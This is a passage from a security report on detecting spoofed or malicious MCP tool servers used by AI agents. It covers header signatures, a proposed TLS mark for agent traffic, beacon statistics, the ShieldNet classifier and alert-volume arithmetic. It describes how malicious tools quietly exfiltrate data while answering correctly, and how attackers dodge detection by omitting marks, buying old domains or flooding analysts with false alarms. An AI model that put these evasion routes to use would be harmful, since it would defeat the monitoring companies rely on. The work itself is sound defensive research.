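A gateway could flag a request if it has the version header, or if its body contains both `initialize` and an MCP version number. This rule would match all three decrypted MCP requests but not the registration form. Checking for the `Mcp-Method` header as well would match no more requests, because a client that follows the specification never sends it without the version header. The `Mcp-Method` header is still useful because it shows what the client asked for.

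All four methods miss the undecrypted call. A hostname search would find it if the server were named mcp.example.com, but an attacker can choose another name.

### Marking agent traffic in the TLS handshake

Sohail proposes a mark that network equipment could read without decryption. When a client starts a TLS connection, its ClientHello usually lists the protocols it can use, such as `h2` for HTTP/2, in the Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation (ALPN) extension. An agent's client would add an entry such as `mcp/1.0` or `agent/rpc` to the list.

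A gateway could then recognise the undecrypted call in the table and block or reroute it. Sohail argues that this would avoid the legal and computing burden of inspecting all encrypted traffic. A company could also decrypt only the marked connections, leaving its employees' banking and medical traffic encrypted. The mark wouldn't reveal the tool name or the arguments.

The proposal would need agreement on what the mark means. ALPN entries normally name the protocol that runs directly over TLS, and for MCP that is a version of HTTP. If the server selected `mcp/1.0`, both sides would have to know which version of HTTP to use. A client could avoid the problem by also listing `h2`, which servers that don't recognise the mark could select instead. A sensor would still detect the mark in the client's list.

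If an agent's honest client marks every tool connection, it will also mark its connection to a remote spoofed server, even if that server does not use the mark, because the client sends the list before the server replies. If clients mark only connections to servers that advertise support, an attacker can avoid the mark by not advertising support. A server could also refuse marked connections in the hope that the client tries again without the mark, although a sensor would have recorded the first attempt.

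The mark doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the client. A fake local server like those in the MIOU campaign can open its own connections and leave the mark out, so a company can't assume that unmarked traffic contains no agent traffic. It also shouldn't exempt marked traffic from other checks, because attackers would then have a reason to add the mark.

The other objection is privacy. The ClientHello is normally unencrypted, so anyone on the path could read the mark, including an internet provider or a café's Wi-Fi operator. They would learn that a machine runs an agent and when it contacts its tools, and the server name would often show whose tools they are. An attacker on the same network could use this to pick out machines likely to hold valuable access tokens. Names such as mcp.example.com already reveal some of this, but the mark would also reveal it for tool servers with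 ordinary names.

Encrypted Client Hello would hide the mark and the server name, including from the company's own sensors. A company could block it on the office network, where those sensors need to read the mark, and leave it on when employees work elsewhere. Outside the office, it would hide the mark only on connections to servers that support it.

Sohail's paper does not discuss either objection. The mark would be most useful on networks where the company can't decrypt traffic, for finding honest shadow servers and spoofed servers that an ordinary agent has connected to. The developers of MCP clients would have to adopt it first. The July 2026 specification instead puts its new labels in HTTP headers, which only equipment that decrypts the traffic can read.

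## Timing, volume and sequence of agent traffic

A sensor can record the timing and size of connections without decrypting them. Security teams use these records to find malware, which tends to contact its operator at regular intervals. AI agents also contact servers automatically, often with no user present. A detector built for malware might therefore flag legitimate agents, or it might miss agent traffic altogether.

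The agent mostly controls how often it sends requests, so it calls a spoofed server at about the same rate as a genuine one. Timing is therefore better evidence of which program is running on the machine than of whether the server it contacts is genuine.

### Why malware makes regular contact

*Malware of the Day*, a tutorial from Active Countermeasures, the security company behind the beacon detector RITA, describes how this pattern developed. Early attack tools such as Metasploit kept one connection open, and defenders learned to look for connections that lasted for days. Attackers then programmed their malware to connect, check for instructions, disconnect and wait before connecting again, which defenders call beaconing. With a 30-second wait, an infected machine makes 8,640 evenly spaced connections to the same address in three days, which no human user would do.

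Attackers responded by adding jitter, a random change to each wait. In Cobalt Strike, an attack-simulation tool that criminals also use, jitter shortens each wait by up to a set percentage. A 40-second wait with 25% jitter varies between 30 and 40 seconds. That range is still narrow, so a detector can look for waits of similar length.

Legitimate software also contacts servers at regular intervals, for example to check the time or look for updates. To reduce false alarms, the software company Elastic's beacon detector by default excludes known beaconing processes and a block of Microsoft addresses (*Network Beaconing Identification*).

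Some agents will also look like beacons. An agent that checks a support queue every five minutes contacts its tool server 288 times a day at fixed intervals. An agent working through a task calls a tool whenever its language model has chosen the next step, so the intervals vary with how much text the model writes and how long each tool takes. A legitimate agent can therefore produce regular or irregular traffic, whereas defenders have traditionally assumed that people produce irregular traffic and malware produces regular traffic.

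### Skewness and deviation

RITA reads connection logs from Zeek, a program that monitors network traffic. For each pair of machines, it measures how symmetrically and how widely the intervals between connections are distributed.

Bowley skewness measures symmetry. Sort the waits and find the quartiles: a quarter of the waits are shorter than $Q_1$, half are shorter than the median $Q_2$, and three quarters are shorter than $Q_3$. Then

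$$
\text{skewness} = \frac{Q_1 + Q_3 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}
$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 0 when $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are equally far from the median, and positive when $Q_3$ is farther away. A few very long waits hardly change it, because the formula uses only the quartiles.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures spread. It is the median distance of the waits from their own median:

$$
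\text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}\bigl(\lvert x_i - \operatorname{median}(x)\rvert\bigr)
$$

Suppose malware tries to connect every 60 seconds, and small network delays produce waits of 58, 59, 59, 60, 60, 60, 61, 61 and 62 seconds. The quartiles are 59, 60 and 61, so the skewness is (59 + 61 − 120) / 2 = 0. The distances from the median are 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 seconds, so the median distance is 1 second.

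For an agent, Sohail used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The main agent profile has a mean logarithm of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the waits are in seconds, the quartiles are

$$
Q_1 = e^{1.5-0.337} \approx 3.20, \qquad Q_2 = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48, \qquad Q_3 = e^{1.5+0.337} \approx 6.28
$$

and the skewness is (3.20 + 6.28 − 8.96) / 3.08, or about 0.17. Half of the waits lie within 1.5 seconds of the median, so the MAD is 1.5 seconds.

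The table adds a 60-second beacon with 25% jitter, assuming that every wait between 45 and 60 seconds is equally likely.

| | 60-second beacon | 60-second beacon with 25% jitter | Agent working through a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 60 s | 52.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Bowley skewness | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| MAD | 1 s | 3.75 s | 1.5 s |
| MAD as a share of the median | 2% | 7% | 33% |

Measured in seconds, the agent's waits vary less than those of the beacon with jitter. They look irregular only relative to the typical wait, so a detector that measures spread in seconds could easily confuse the two. Skewness is low in all three cases.

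### Sohail's test of Suricata and RITA

In the testbed described earlier, Sohail checked whether two common tools flagged agent traffic. The traffic generator had eleven profiles, each with its own timing. One imitated a person browsing the web, one routine automation, and two malware. The agent profiles included an agent working through a task, a group of agents calling tools at machine speed, a burst of requests at start-up, and tools that return very large replies.

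Sohail ran every profile over ordinary TLS, TLS with inspection and unencrypted HTTP. Each combination had five 60-second runs, for a total of 165.

Suricata, an intrusion detection program, compared the traffic with 44,236 rules from the free Emerging Threats Open collection. No rule for malware or data theft fired in any run. The only alerts came from two agent profiles over unencrypted HTTP, where the generator had left out a request header. Sohail reports an average of 0.25 alerts per run for each profile. That figure can't be right, because an average of whole numbers over five runs must be a multiple of 0.2, but the error doesn't affect the main result.

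Suricata raised no alerts on the simulated malware, but this is weak evidence of a gap in its detection. Its rules mostly match the known content of real attacks, and the generator imitated only the timing and size of malware traffic.

With TLS inspection, Suricata could read the agents' complete tool calls but still raised no alert. A company that wants Suricata to flag suspicious tool calls will therefore have to write its own rules. Sohail suggests scripts that follow the exchange of MCP messages and look for unusual arguments or too many remote commands.

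RITA gives each pair of machines a beacon score from 0 to 1. Sohail treats 0.8 or more as a sign of malware, citing guidelines from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Every profile scored 0.0 under all three conditions. Sohail concludes that RITA misses agent traffic because the uneven waits between an agent's calls produce high skewness and deviation, which push the score towards zero.

### Why the scores may have been zero

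The simulated malware also scored 0.0. Sohail explains that each of those runs contained fewer than 12 connection records, and that RITA reports 0.0 when it has too few connections to calculate stable quartiles. The testbed therefore had no positive control, a case that a working test should flag. An agent's score of zero might mean that RITA misses agents or that no traffic could have scored higher in so short a run.

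Sohail ran RITA separately on a published recording of malware traffic and obtained a reference score of 0.85. This suggests the software was working, but not that it could detect anything in the one-minute runs.

The main agent profile probably also had too few connections. Its average wait is $e^{1.5+0.5^2/2}$, or about 5.1 seconds, so it makes about 12 requests a minute. A run would contain only about 12 records even if every request opened a new connection, and fewer if requests shared connections, as they seem to have done in the faster malware profile. Sohail justified the length of the runs by the number of requests, although RITA counts connections.

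High skewness is not a convincing explanation either, because the agent's waits were more symmetrical than those of both controls. The agent's skewness was only 0.17. The routine automation profile used an exponential distribution, which always has a Bowley skewness of about 0.26. The browsing profile used a Weibull distribution with a shape value of 1, which is the same as an exponential distribution. The profile for a group of agents was regular by design, so uneven waits can't explain its score.

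RITA's documentation supports the simpler explanation. pkg.go.dev's *config* (2024), which documents the settings of RITA 5.0.8, lists a threshold for the number of unique connections but doesn't give its default value. The score combines the timing, size and duration of connections with a histogram of when they occurred. Some settings are based on the number of hours in which RITA saw traffic, and a one-minute run can fall within at most two of those hours.

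Active Countermeasures also expects much longer recordings for its program RITA, which it presents as a way to look at communication over "much larger timeframes" than a single TCP stream. The company's *RITA (Real Intelligence Threat Analytics)* describes a typical installation that imports new logs every hour into a dataset of current traffic. Its *AC-Hunter User Guide* (2023) says that AC-Hunter, the company's commercial product, needs at least two hours of data before it shows any results.

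With a suitable recording, RITA can detect beacons about as irregular as the simulated agent. In a test from Active Countermeasures' *Malware of the Day*, RITA rated a 30-second beacon with 25% jitter as critical. The waits ranged from 22 to 30 seconds, so their MAD was probably between 1 and 2 seconds, close to the agent's 1.5. In Active Countermeasures' sample output from an older version of RITA, a pair of machines with only 24 connections scored 0.833. Most of those connections were half an hour apart, so the recording covered many hours.

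A better test would run each profile for a day, include a beacon that RITA is known to detect, and report the number of connections beside each score. It would also include recorded traffic from real agents, because the lognormal waits are an assumption about how long a model takes to choose its next step. Sohail's experiment gives good evidence that the standard Suricata rules don't flag tool calls, but it doesn't show how RITA would score a day of agent traffic.

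### Using beacon scores on a network with agents

If RITA and similar tools score agents, those that run on a schedule will probably cause the most false alarms. Active Countermeasures advises AC-Hunter users to treat connections that score above 98% as highly suspect, investigate those between 80% and 98%, and assume that lower-scoring ones are probably not beacons. An agent that checks a queue every five minutes could easily score above 80%.

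An analyst who finds that a beacon is harmless can safelist it, which removes it from later results. AC-Hunter can safelist a single address, a pair of addresses, or an entire organisation or autonomous system. Safelisting a whole organisation or system is risky for tool servers, because it also hides beacons to any server that an attacker rents from the same cloud provider. Even an entry for one pair of addresses hides all traffic between them.

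Grouping traffic by hostname avoids part of this problem. AC-Hunter can look for regular contact with a hostname as well as an address, so it can follow a server whose address keeps changing. On a shared network such as Cloudflare's, grouping by hostname also separates a person's browsing from an agent's tool calls to the same address, unless Encrypted Client Hello hides the hostnames.

If the sensor sits between the gateway and the internet, all connections appear to come from the gateway, and the calls of many agents to one server merge into a single irregular stream that could hide a beacon from one laptop. To avoid this, a company can place the sensor on the employees' side of the gateway. AC-Hunter also has a separate analysis for web traffic that passes through a proxy.

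RITA can also be configured to raise or lower a score based on how many machines contact a destination and how recently it first appeared. These adjustments are more useful than timing for finding spoofed servers, because a server that one developer connected yesterday will be rare and new, whether or not it is legitimate.

### Sizes and durations

Malware waiting for commands tends to send the same short request and receive the same short reply each time. In the sample data from Active Countermeasures, one machine made 108,858 connections to the same address, and 108,319 of them were 89 bytes in size. Elastic's *network beaconing framework* therefore describes a detector that looks for connections at regular intervals with little variation in the number of bytes sent in each direction.

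Most tool calls should vary more in size, because the request contains the tool's arguments and the reply contains its results. But an agent that repeatedly checks an empty queue could send and receive almost the same number of bytes each time. Sohail's testbed can't show how much real tool traffic varies in size, because its mock server chose the size of each reply at random between 500 and 2,000 bytes.

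Long connections are another traditional sign of malware, and RITA reports them separately. They may also cause false alarms, because MCP clients can keep streams and connections open between calls.

Traffic volume is most useful when a company knows what is normal for a particular server. Suppose agents usually send an order server a few hundred bytes per query, and one agent then sends it 40 MB. The server might have become malicious and prompted the agent to upload files, or an employee might have started a large import. Someone should check the connection in either case. A newly connected spoofed server has no such history, but a company can compare its traffic with that of the agent's other tool servers.

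Theft can also involve too little data to notice. An access token usually fits in a single request, and a legitimate client sends it with every call that requires it. If the agent sends the token to a spoofed server, the traffic volume will look normal even though the attacker can now use the account.

### How ShieldNet examines a sequence of events

A tool can give a correct answer while its code does something unrelated in the background. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for this by examining the whole sequence of network events during a tool call.

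In one example, a user asks an agent for the local time in Kolkata. The agent calls a tool named `get_current_time`, which returns the right answer. Meanwhile, the tool's code sends dozens of requests to a device on the internal network using SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. An administrator's software might send similar requests every day, but looking up the time doesn't require them.

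ShieldNet processes each tool call in five steps:

1. A proxy on the agent's machine decrypts web traffic, and a second program records all packets. The system blocks UDP port 443 so that applications can't avoid the proxy by using QUIC, a newer transport protocol for web traffic.
2. A program converts the packets into events, such as a DNS query, a TLS handshake or an SNMP request. Each event has a time, a source, a destination and a few details. The program discards unrelated traffic, such as software updates.
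3. The program inserts the decrypted web requests and replies among the other events in order of time.
4. It writes each event as a line of text.
5. A small language model reads the lines and labels the call as benign or as a particular type of attack.

The language model is Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters), which Yuan and colleagues trained further on about 6,000 labelled examples. For live monitoring, the system checks the latest 100 events after every 50 new packets it records.

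Yuan and colleagues write that ShieldNet doesn't depend on a tool's inputs and outputs, but the decrypted events include the agent's traffic to its own language model. In the Kolkata example, these events contain the user's question, the names of the available tools and the tool's answer. The classifier can therefore compare what the user asked for with what happened on the network. A gateway that decrypts only tool calls would not have this context, so the published results might not apply to it.

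### The benchmark and its results

Yuan and colleagues made many malicious tools from real MCP servers to test the system. A coding agent inserted attack code into each tool but left its name, description and normal answers unchanged. The attacks followed 29 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attacks included scanning the network for other machines, copying files from shared drives and hiding messages in DNS queries.

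Another agent then called the tools in isolated containers while the system recorded the traffic. The resulting benchmark, SC-Inject-Bench, has 109 servers, 984 tools and 19,961 combinations of server, tool and technique. An appendix gives higher figures, 122 servers and 1,105 tools.

The table compares ShieldNet with other detectors that read the same network recordings. The false-positive rate is the share of benign recordings that a detector flags. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines precision (the share of flagged recordings that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious recordings that the detector flags).

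| Detector | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldNet | 0.8% | 0.995 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 0.854 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-0.6B without further training | 84.7% | 0.774 |
| Suricata | 0% | 0.062 |
| Safe-NID, a machine-learning detector | 100% | 0.974 |

Safe-NID flagged every benign recording and still had an F1 of 0.974. This is possible because most of the recordings were malicious. If a detector flags everything, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the malicious share $p$, so

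$$
F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p} = 0.974 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.95
$$

About 95% of the recordings were thus malicious, while nearly all tool calls on a real network would be benign. ShieldNet's false-positive rate is therefore a better guide to its quality than its F1. The two figures imply that ShieldNet detected about 99% of the malicious recordings and wrongly flagged about one benign recording in 125. That error rate could still produce many false alarms on a busy network.

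When the researchers counted a tool as malicious if any of its recordings was flagged, the false-positive rate rose to 2.2% and F1 was 0.998. ShieldNet increased the agent's response time by about 21%.

To test how well ShieldNet generalises, Yuan and colleagues left 17 categories of server out of its training data. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of benign tools from these categories, compared with 2.0% from familiar ones, and F1 was almost the same. They also left out three types of attack. F1 was 0.981 for attacks that use standard encodings, 0.982 for those that send a secret signal to open a closed port or start a task, and 0.949 for those that hide commands in ordinary web traffic, which most resemble normal tool traffic. Judging by Safe-NID's scores, only about 38% of the examples in these tests were malicious, so F1 is more informative here.

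The way Yuan and colleagues confirmed their attacks may have made detection easier. Each piece of attack code also sent a harmless signal, such as a ping, to show that it had run. They kept a malicious recording only if it contained this signal, and a ping appears in the events for the Kolkata example. They describe filtering out software updates and the proxy's own traffic, but not the signal. If it stayed in the data, the classifier could have learned to recognise the signal instead of the attack. This could also explain the good results on unfamiliar attacks, which they attribute to the model learning what benign traffic looks like. Repeating the tests with the signal removed from every recording could settle the question.

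ShieldNet also depends heavily on decryption. Without it, the false-positive rate rose to 89.6%, because the classifier mislabeled encrypted agent traffic as data theft. F1 was still 0.977, again because so many of the examples were malicious. A company that collects only flow records and TLS handshakes therefore could not use the system in its present form.

Yuan and colleagues also connected Claude Code to some of the malicious servers and showed ShieldNet detecting attacks as they happened. Live monitoring is therefore possible, but they don't report an error rate for it.

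### Applying sequence analysis to spoofed servers

ShieldNet detects malicious code that runs inside a tool on the monitored machine. Yuan and colleagues did not test it on servers that impersonate other servers, and most of the evidence would be missing if the impostor were remote. The impostor's code runs on the attacker's machine, so if it copies the agent's data to another server, that connection never crosses the company's network. The company can record only the call and the reply, which may look the same as an exchange with the genuine server.

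A fake local server is a much closer match. For the MIOU servers, ShieldNet's method could place the payload download and the outgoing data in one sequence with the agent's activity. But the malware in those servers started running before any tool call, so recording should start when the host launches the server.

A company can apply the same idea without a trained classifier if a monitor reports any connection from a local server to a host that isn't listed in the server's inventory record. A tool that reads the machine's clock, for example, should make no network connections. The monitor needs data on which program opened each connection, which a network sensor can't supply. AC-Hunter can get this data from BeaKer, a companion tool that, according to Active Countermeasures, shows which process generated a connection.

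For remote servers, a gateway with TLS inspection could look for changes in an established sequence of messages. For example, an order lookup normally takes one request and one reply. If the server starts requesting more information during every lookup, the gateway can count the extra rounds. This change might come from a new owner of an abandoned domain, or from an honest vendor that has added a confirmation step.

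An impostor that relays calls to the genuine server may also slow replies, because each call has to travel to the impostor, on to the genuine server and back. A sensor can compare how long the server takes to answer the TCP handshake with how long it takes to answer a tool call. If the handshake is as fast as before but the calls have become slower, something behind the first machine is causing the delay. However, genuine servers are often behind proxies too, and a slow database has the same effect. An attacker who rents a machine near the genuine server would add only a few milliseconds.

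## Combining signals and counting false alarms

Every check described so far can flag an honest server, so the share of alerts that are real depends on how rare spoofed servers are as well as how accurate the check is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because 1% of the many healthy people also test positive. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore the base rate, which is the share of people who have the disease.

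For spoofed servers, Bayes' theorem gives

$$
P(\text{spoofed}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{P(\text{spoofed})\,P(\text{alert}\mid\text{spoofed})}{P(\text{spoofed})\,P(\text{alert}\mid\text{spoofed})+P(\text{honest})\,P(\text{alert}\mid\text{honest})}
$$

When nearly all traffic is honest, the last term dominates. Axelsson's example is a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to about 58%. If it caught every intrusion but had a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alerts would be real.

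Anomaly detection, which learns what normal traffic looks like and flags everything else, has particular difficulty reaching such low rates. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in 2010 that it does poorly on networks because normal traffic varies so widely. Sohail, who cites them, traces the problem to a closed-world assumption, meaning that the detector treats its training data as a complete description of normal traffic even though a real network keeps producing traffic that the data didn't contain. For example, a detector trained on MCP traffic in June 2026 would have had no examples of the headers introduced in the July version and might have flagged every client that upgraded.

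### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, 10 of them to spoofed servers, and a classifier examines the network trace of each call. It detects 99% of the spoofed calls and wrongly flags 0.8% of the legitimate ones, the false-positive rate that Yuan and colleagues measured for ShieldNet. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{real alerts} &= 10 \times 0.99 = 9.9\\
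\text{false alerts} &= 99{,}990 \times 0.008 \approx 800\\
\text{share of alerts that are real} &= \frac{9.9}{9.9+800} \approx 1.2\%
\end{aligned}
$$

At ten minutes per alert, the company would need about 135 hours of analysts' time a day. The false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 80, to about 1 in 10,000, for half the alerts to be real.

Both assumptions about the traffic may be too favourable. Many companies probably have no calls to spoofed servers on most days. With one such call a day, only about 0.1% of alerts would be real. The 0.8% comes from recordings made in containers, and a working network would have more varied traffic. Axelsson noticed a similar weakness in a large test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The detectors caught far fewer unfamiliar attacks, but their false alarms didn't increase. He suspected that the testers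 had varied the attacks and left the background traffic unchanged.

### Requiring a second signal

Suppose the company also checks the age of each server's domain, and this check flags 80% of calls to spoofed servers and 1% of legitimate calls. We assume for now that its errors are independent of the classifier's. The company can raise an alert when either the check or the classifier flags a call, or only when both do.

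| Alert when | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real | Spoofed calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier fires | 9.9 | 800 | 1.2% | 0.1 |
| The domain is new | 8.0 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 2.0 |
| Either happens | 10.0 | 1,792 | 0.6% | 0.02 |
| Both happen | 7.9 | 8 | 50% | 2.1 |

Requiring both signals removes 99% of the classifier's false alerts, at the cost of missing about two of the ten spoofed calls. The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how the evidence accumulates. Each signal multiplies the odds by its strength, the same ratio that an earlier section used to judge a server's location:

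$$
\frac{10}{99{,}990}\times\frac{0.99}{0.008}\times\frac{0.80}{0.01}\approx 0.99
$$

Odds of 0.99 to 1 are a probability of about 50%.

The misses may matter less if one agent made all ten calls to the same server, because a single alert would be enough to find that server. If the ten calls went to ten servers, the company would miss two of them. An attacker may also know about the domain-age check and buy an old domain to avoid it. The company would then miss every call to that server, whatever the classifier's result.

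### Why independence often fails

The calculation multiplies 0.8% by 1%, which is correct only if legitimate calls that the classifier wrongly flags are no more likely than other legitimate calls to go to new domains. They probably are more likely to, because a start-up's tool is likely to have a new domain and may also behave in ways that the classifier's training data didn't include.

Suppose 30% of the classifier's false alerts concern new domains, while the check still fires on 1% of all legitimate calls. Requiring both signals then leaves 240 false alerts a day instead of 8, and only about 3% of alerts are real. Overlap among the spoofed calls matters much less, because at these detection rates both signals will fire on between 7.9 and 8.0 of the ten spoofed calls.

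The effect is worse when two checks measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the company adds a certificate check that, like the domain check, fires on 80% of spoofed calls and 1% of legitimate ones. As with the look-alike domain in the earlier comparison, a new domain normally has a new certificate, whoever owns it, and it hasn't had time to gain a reputation. Once an analyst knows that the domain is new, the certificate and the missing reputation add almost nothing, and the probability that an alert is real stays near 50%. An analyst who treated all three signals as independent would put it at almost 99%.

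A company can measure how often both checks flag the same legitimate traffic by sampling the classifier alerts that analysts closed as false and finding the share that also triggered the other check. The calculation should use that share rather than the other check's overall false-positive rate. Real attacks will be too rare to measure detection the same way, so the company can set up harmless spoofed servers and have test agents call them.

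Signals are more likely to be independent if they have different causes. For example, one signal might be that a server's name closely resembles an approved one, and another might be a record from the employee's machine showing that a project file had just changed the agent's settings. A start-up's legitimate server would not be especially likely to trigger either.

The allowlist can also filter calls before they reach the classifier. If it covers 98% of legitimate calls and none of the spoofed ones, the classifier has to examine only about 2,000 legitimate calls a day. It then raises about 16 false alerts and 10 real ones, so 38% of alerts are real. That share is nearly as high as when alerts require a new domain, and the filter loses almost no detections of servers at unlisted names. However, the classifier would no longer examine calls to approved names, so it would miss tampered DNS records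 and compromised servers.

### Counting calls or servers

An analyst investigates a server, not each call to it, so grouping alerts by server seems an obvious way to reduce the workload. Suppose the legitimate calls in the example go to 200 servers, with 500 calls each. If the classifier makes its errors at random, the chance that an honest server triggers at least one false alert in a day is

$$
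1-0.992^{500}\approx 98\%
$$

The company would then investigate 196 of its 200 honest servers every day. On a smaller scale, the same effect raised ShieldNet's false-positive rate from 0.8% per recording to 2.2% per tool. Tools in daily use would produce far more recordings.

The company could instead alert when the classifier flags at least a tenth of a server's calls. An honest server would have about 4 in 500 calls flagged, far below the limit, while a spoofed server would have nearly all of them flagged.

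False alerts are rarely random. A legitimate backup tool that uploads large files may look like data theft on every call and exceed any limit. Such clustering reduces the work, though, because 800 false alerts about two servers require only two investigations. To know whether its false alerts are clustered, a company has to record which servers they concern as well as how many there are.

### Published alert volumes

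Nobody appears to have published alert volumes or error rates for detecting spoofed tool servers on a working network. Sohail's testbed and Yuan and colleagues' benchmark used artificial traffic. Gerstenhaber and Johnson describe Cloudflare's detector but don't give its alert volume or error rate. *MCP Servers Are the New Shadow IT*, from the security vendor dope.security, lists 56 domains that served MCP traffic to the vendor's customers. That count suggests that a company may have far fewer servers than calls to review, but it doesn't show how often the detection was right.

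The closest figures concern network alerts in general. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies the security team of NCSA, a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Its Zeek sensors raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or more than 60,000 a day. The study also used reports of 227 true attacks between 2002 and 2022, about one a month on average. These figures don't give an error rate, because they cover different periods and one attack can cause many alerts. But a security team that already receives this many alerts has little time for 800 more a day.

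The "benign triggers" in the paper's title are a useful category for tool servers. An alert is a benign trigger when the rule worked correctly but there was no attack, as when a monitor reports an unlisted server that turns out to belong to an honest vendor. Reporting an exam website as a tool server because its name contains "mcp" is instead an error in the rule. Approving the vendor's server prevents the first kind of alert from recurring, while the second requires a better rule. A company that counts both together as false positives can't tell whether it needs to approve more servers or improve its rules.

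### Rules that create unnecessary work

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules at a security operations centre, reports that rules create more work for analysts when they don't limit repeated alerts, don't distinguish successful attacks from unsuccessful ones, or rely on a proxy for an attack. A monitor that treats a new domain as a sign of spoofing relies on such a proxy. Rules that match a general characteristic also create more work, although they are meant to catch more attacks.

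For tool servers, a company could raise one alert per server per day and give failed TLS handshakes a lower priority than completed tool calls. The researchers found that applying their principles could reduce a centre's workload without losing coverage.

A rule in one MCP monitoring tool shows the problem with general characteristics. According to *Traffic Analysis Detections*, the tool's documentation, the rule reports "reconnaissance" when a client requests the list of tools, then the list of resources, and then calls a tool. The documentation warns that normal clients also list tools before calling them. If honest and malicious clients are equally likely to follow this sequence, the alert is no evidence of an attack.

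### How false alarms affect analysts

Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring a detector if half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet tested it in computer security. Later experiments support part of his concern. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes one by Dutt and colleagues, in which two groups trained on different sets of simulated alarms and then took the same test. People who had trained on a set with 52% real threats caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms than those who had trained on a set with 12%. A queue full of false alerts may therefore make analysts less accurate as well as busier.

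Even experienced staff make mistakes and may not be able to explain their decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own network. They judged 83% correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. The sample is small, and perhaps none of the alarms involved agents. If analysts were equally accurate on the classifier's 800 false alerts, they would still pass on about 136 for further investigation.

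An attacker can exploit a monitor that raises many false alarms. In one of Sohail's threat scenarios, false alerts about honest agents lead defenders to suppress real alarms. If a company silences every alert about unfamiliar tool servers, an attacker no longer needs to hide a spoofed one from the monitor.

### Alerting or blocking by default

An allowlist that blocks unlisted servers avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to estimate whether a server is malicious. In the example, it would block about 2,000 legitimate calls a day along with the 10 spoofed ones. Only 0.5% of the blocked calls would be dangerous, which would be impractical for a queue of alerts, but analysts don't have to examine blocked calls individually.

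Employees bear the cost instead. Someone who has found a useful new tool can't use it until the company approves it, and an agent may fail halfway through a task. Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how it compares with the cost of a leak. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

$$
P(\text{spoofed}) > \frac{C_{\text{interruption}}}{C_{\text{interruption}}+C_{\text{leak}}}
$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an interruption costs $20 and a leak costs $50,000. The threshold for blocking is then about 0.04%. The unlisted calls, at 0.5%, are well above it. The average for all tool calls is only 0.01%, so blocking every call would cost more than it saved. A rule can therefore be too imprecise for alerts but still suitable for blocking.

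Timing also favours blocking, because an alert may come too late to protect an access token. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on the base-rate problem, notes that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so it proposes policies based on waiting before responding. Waiting makes sense for a suspicious user whose later behaviour will provide more evidence, but less so for a connection that can expose a credential in its first second.

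Blocking moves part of the base-rate problem to the approval process. An employee deceived by a fake PayPal server will ask the company in good faith to approve it. Most requests will be for legitimate servers, so the reviewer may get used to saying yes. If approval takes too long, employees have a reason to use a personal device or run a copy of the tool locally, where the gateway can't check it.

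### Observing, approving, then blocking

A company that introduces the rules in stages, as Gerstenhaber and Johnson recommend, can also measure the rules' errors before they affect anyone. An administrator can use the gateway's logs to count how many requests, servers and employees a planned blocking rule would have affected.

1. **Observe.** The company logs tool calls for several weeks and groups them by server. It raises alerts only for strong evidence, such as a domain on a list of known threats or a name that closely imitates an approved one.
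2. **Approve.** Reviewers start with the servers that most employees use, since each approval then removes many calls from the unlisted group. They still confirm who operates each one.
3. **Block.** The company blocks unlisted servers for agents with access to sensitive data first, then for the rest. It gives employees a quick way to request an approval.

The number of legitimate tools waiting for review equals the rate at which employees find them multiplied by the average time a review takes. If employees find five a week and a review takes two days, one or two will be waiting at any time. If a review takes four weeks, 20 will be waiting. A company that can't review tools quickly should expect employees to resist blocking, however complete its first allowlist was.

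Alerts remain useful after blocking begins. Cloudflare's tutorial on finding MCP traffic treats blocked requests as a sign that existing policies work, but a blocked call to a spoofed server also shows that something added the server's address to an agent's settings. Whatever added it may have changed other settings too, and the agent will try to reach the server again when it runs on a network without the gateway.

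### What to check first after an alert

Suppose the monitor reports that an agent has called tools.exarnple.com. Proving who runs the server could take days, so the analyst first finds out what the agent has already sent.

1. **Did the request get through?** The gateway log shows whether it allowed or blocked the request. If it blocked every one, the investigation is less urgent.
2. **What did the request contain?** With TLS inspection, the analyst can see whether it carried an access token and whether the agent called a tool or only asked for a list. If an unknown server received a token, the analyst should revoke it immediately. Issuing a new one costs little if the server turns out to be honest.
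3. **Which server is it supposed to be?** The analyst compares the full hostname with the inventory and the vendor's own documentation. A match with an approved server on an unapproved route points to a bypassed gateway, not a spoofed server.
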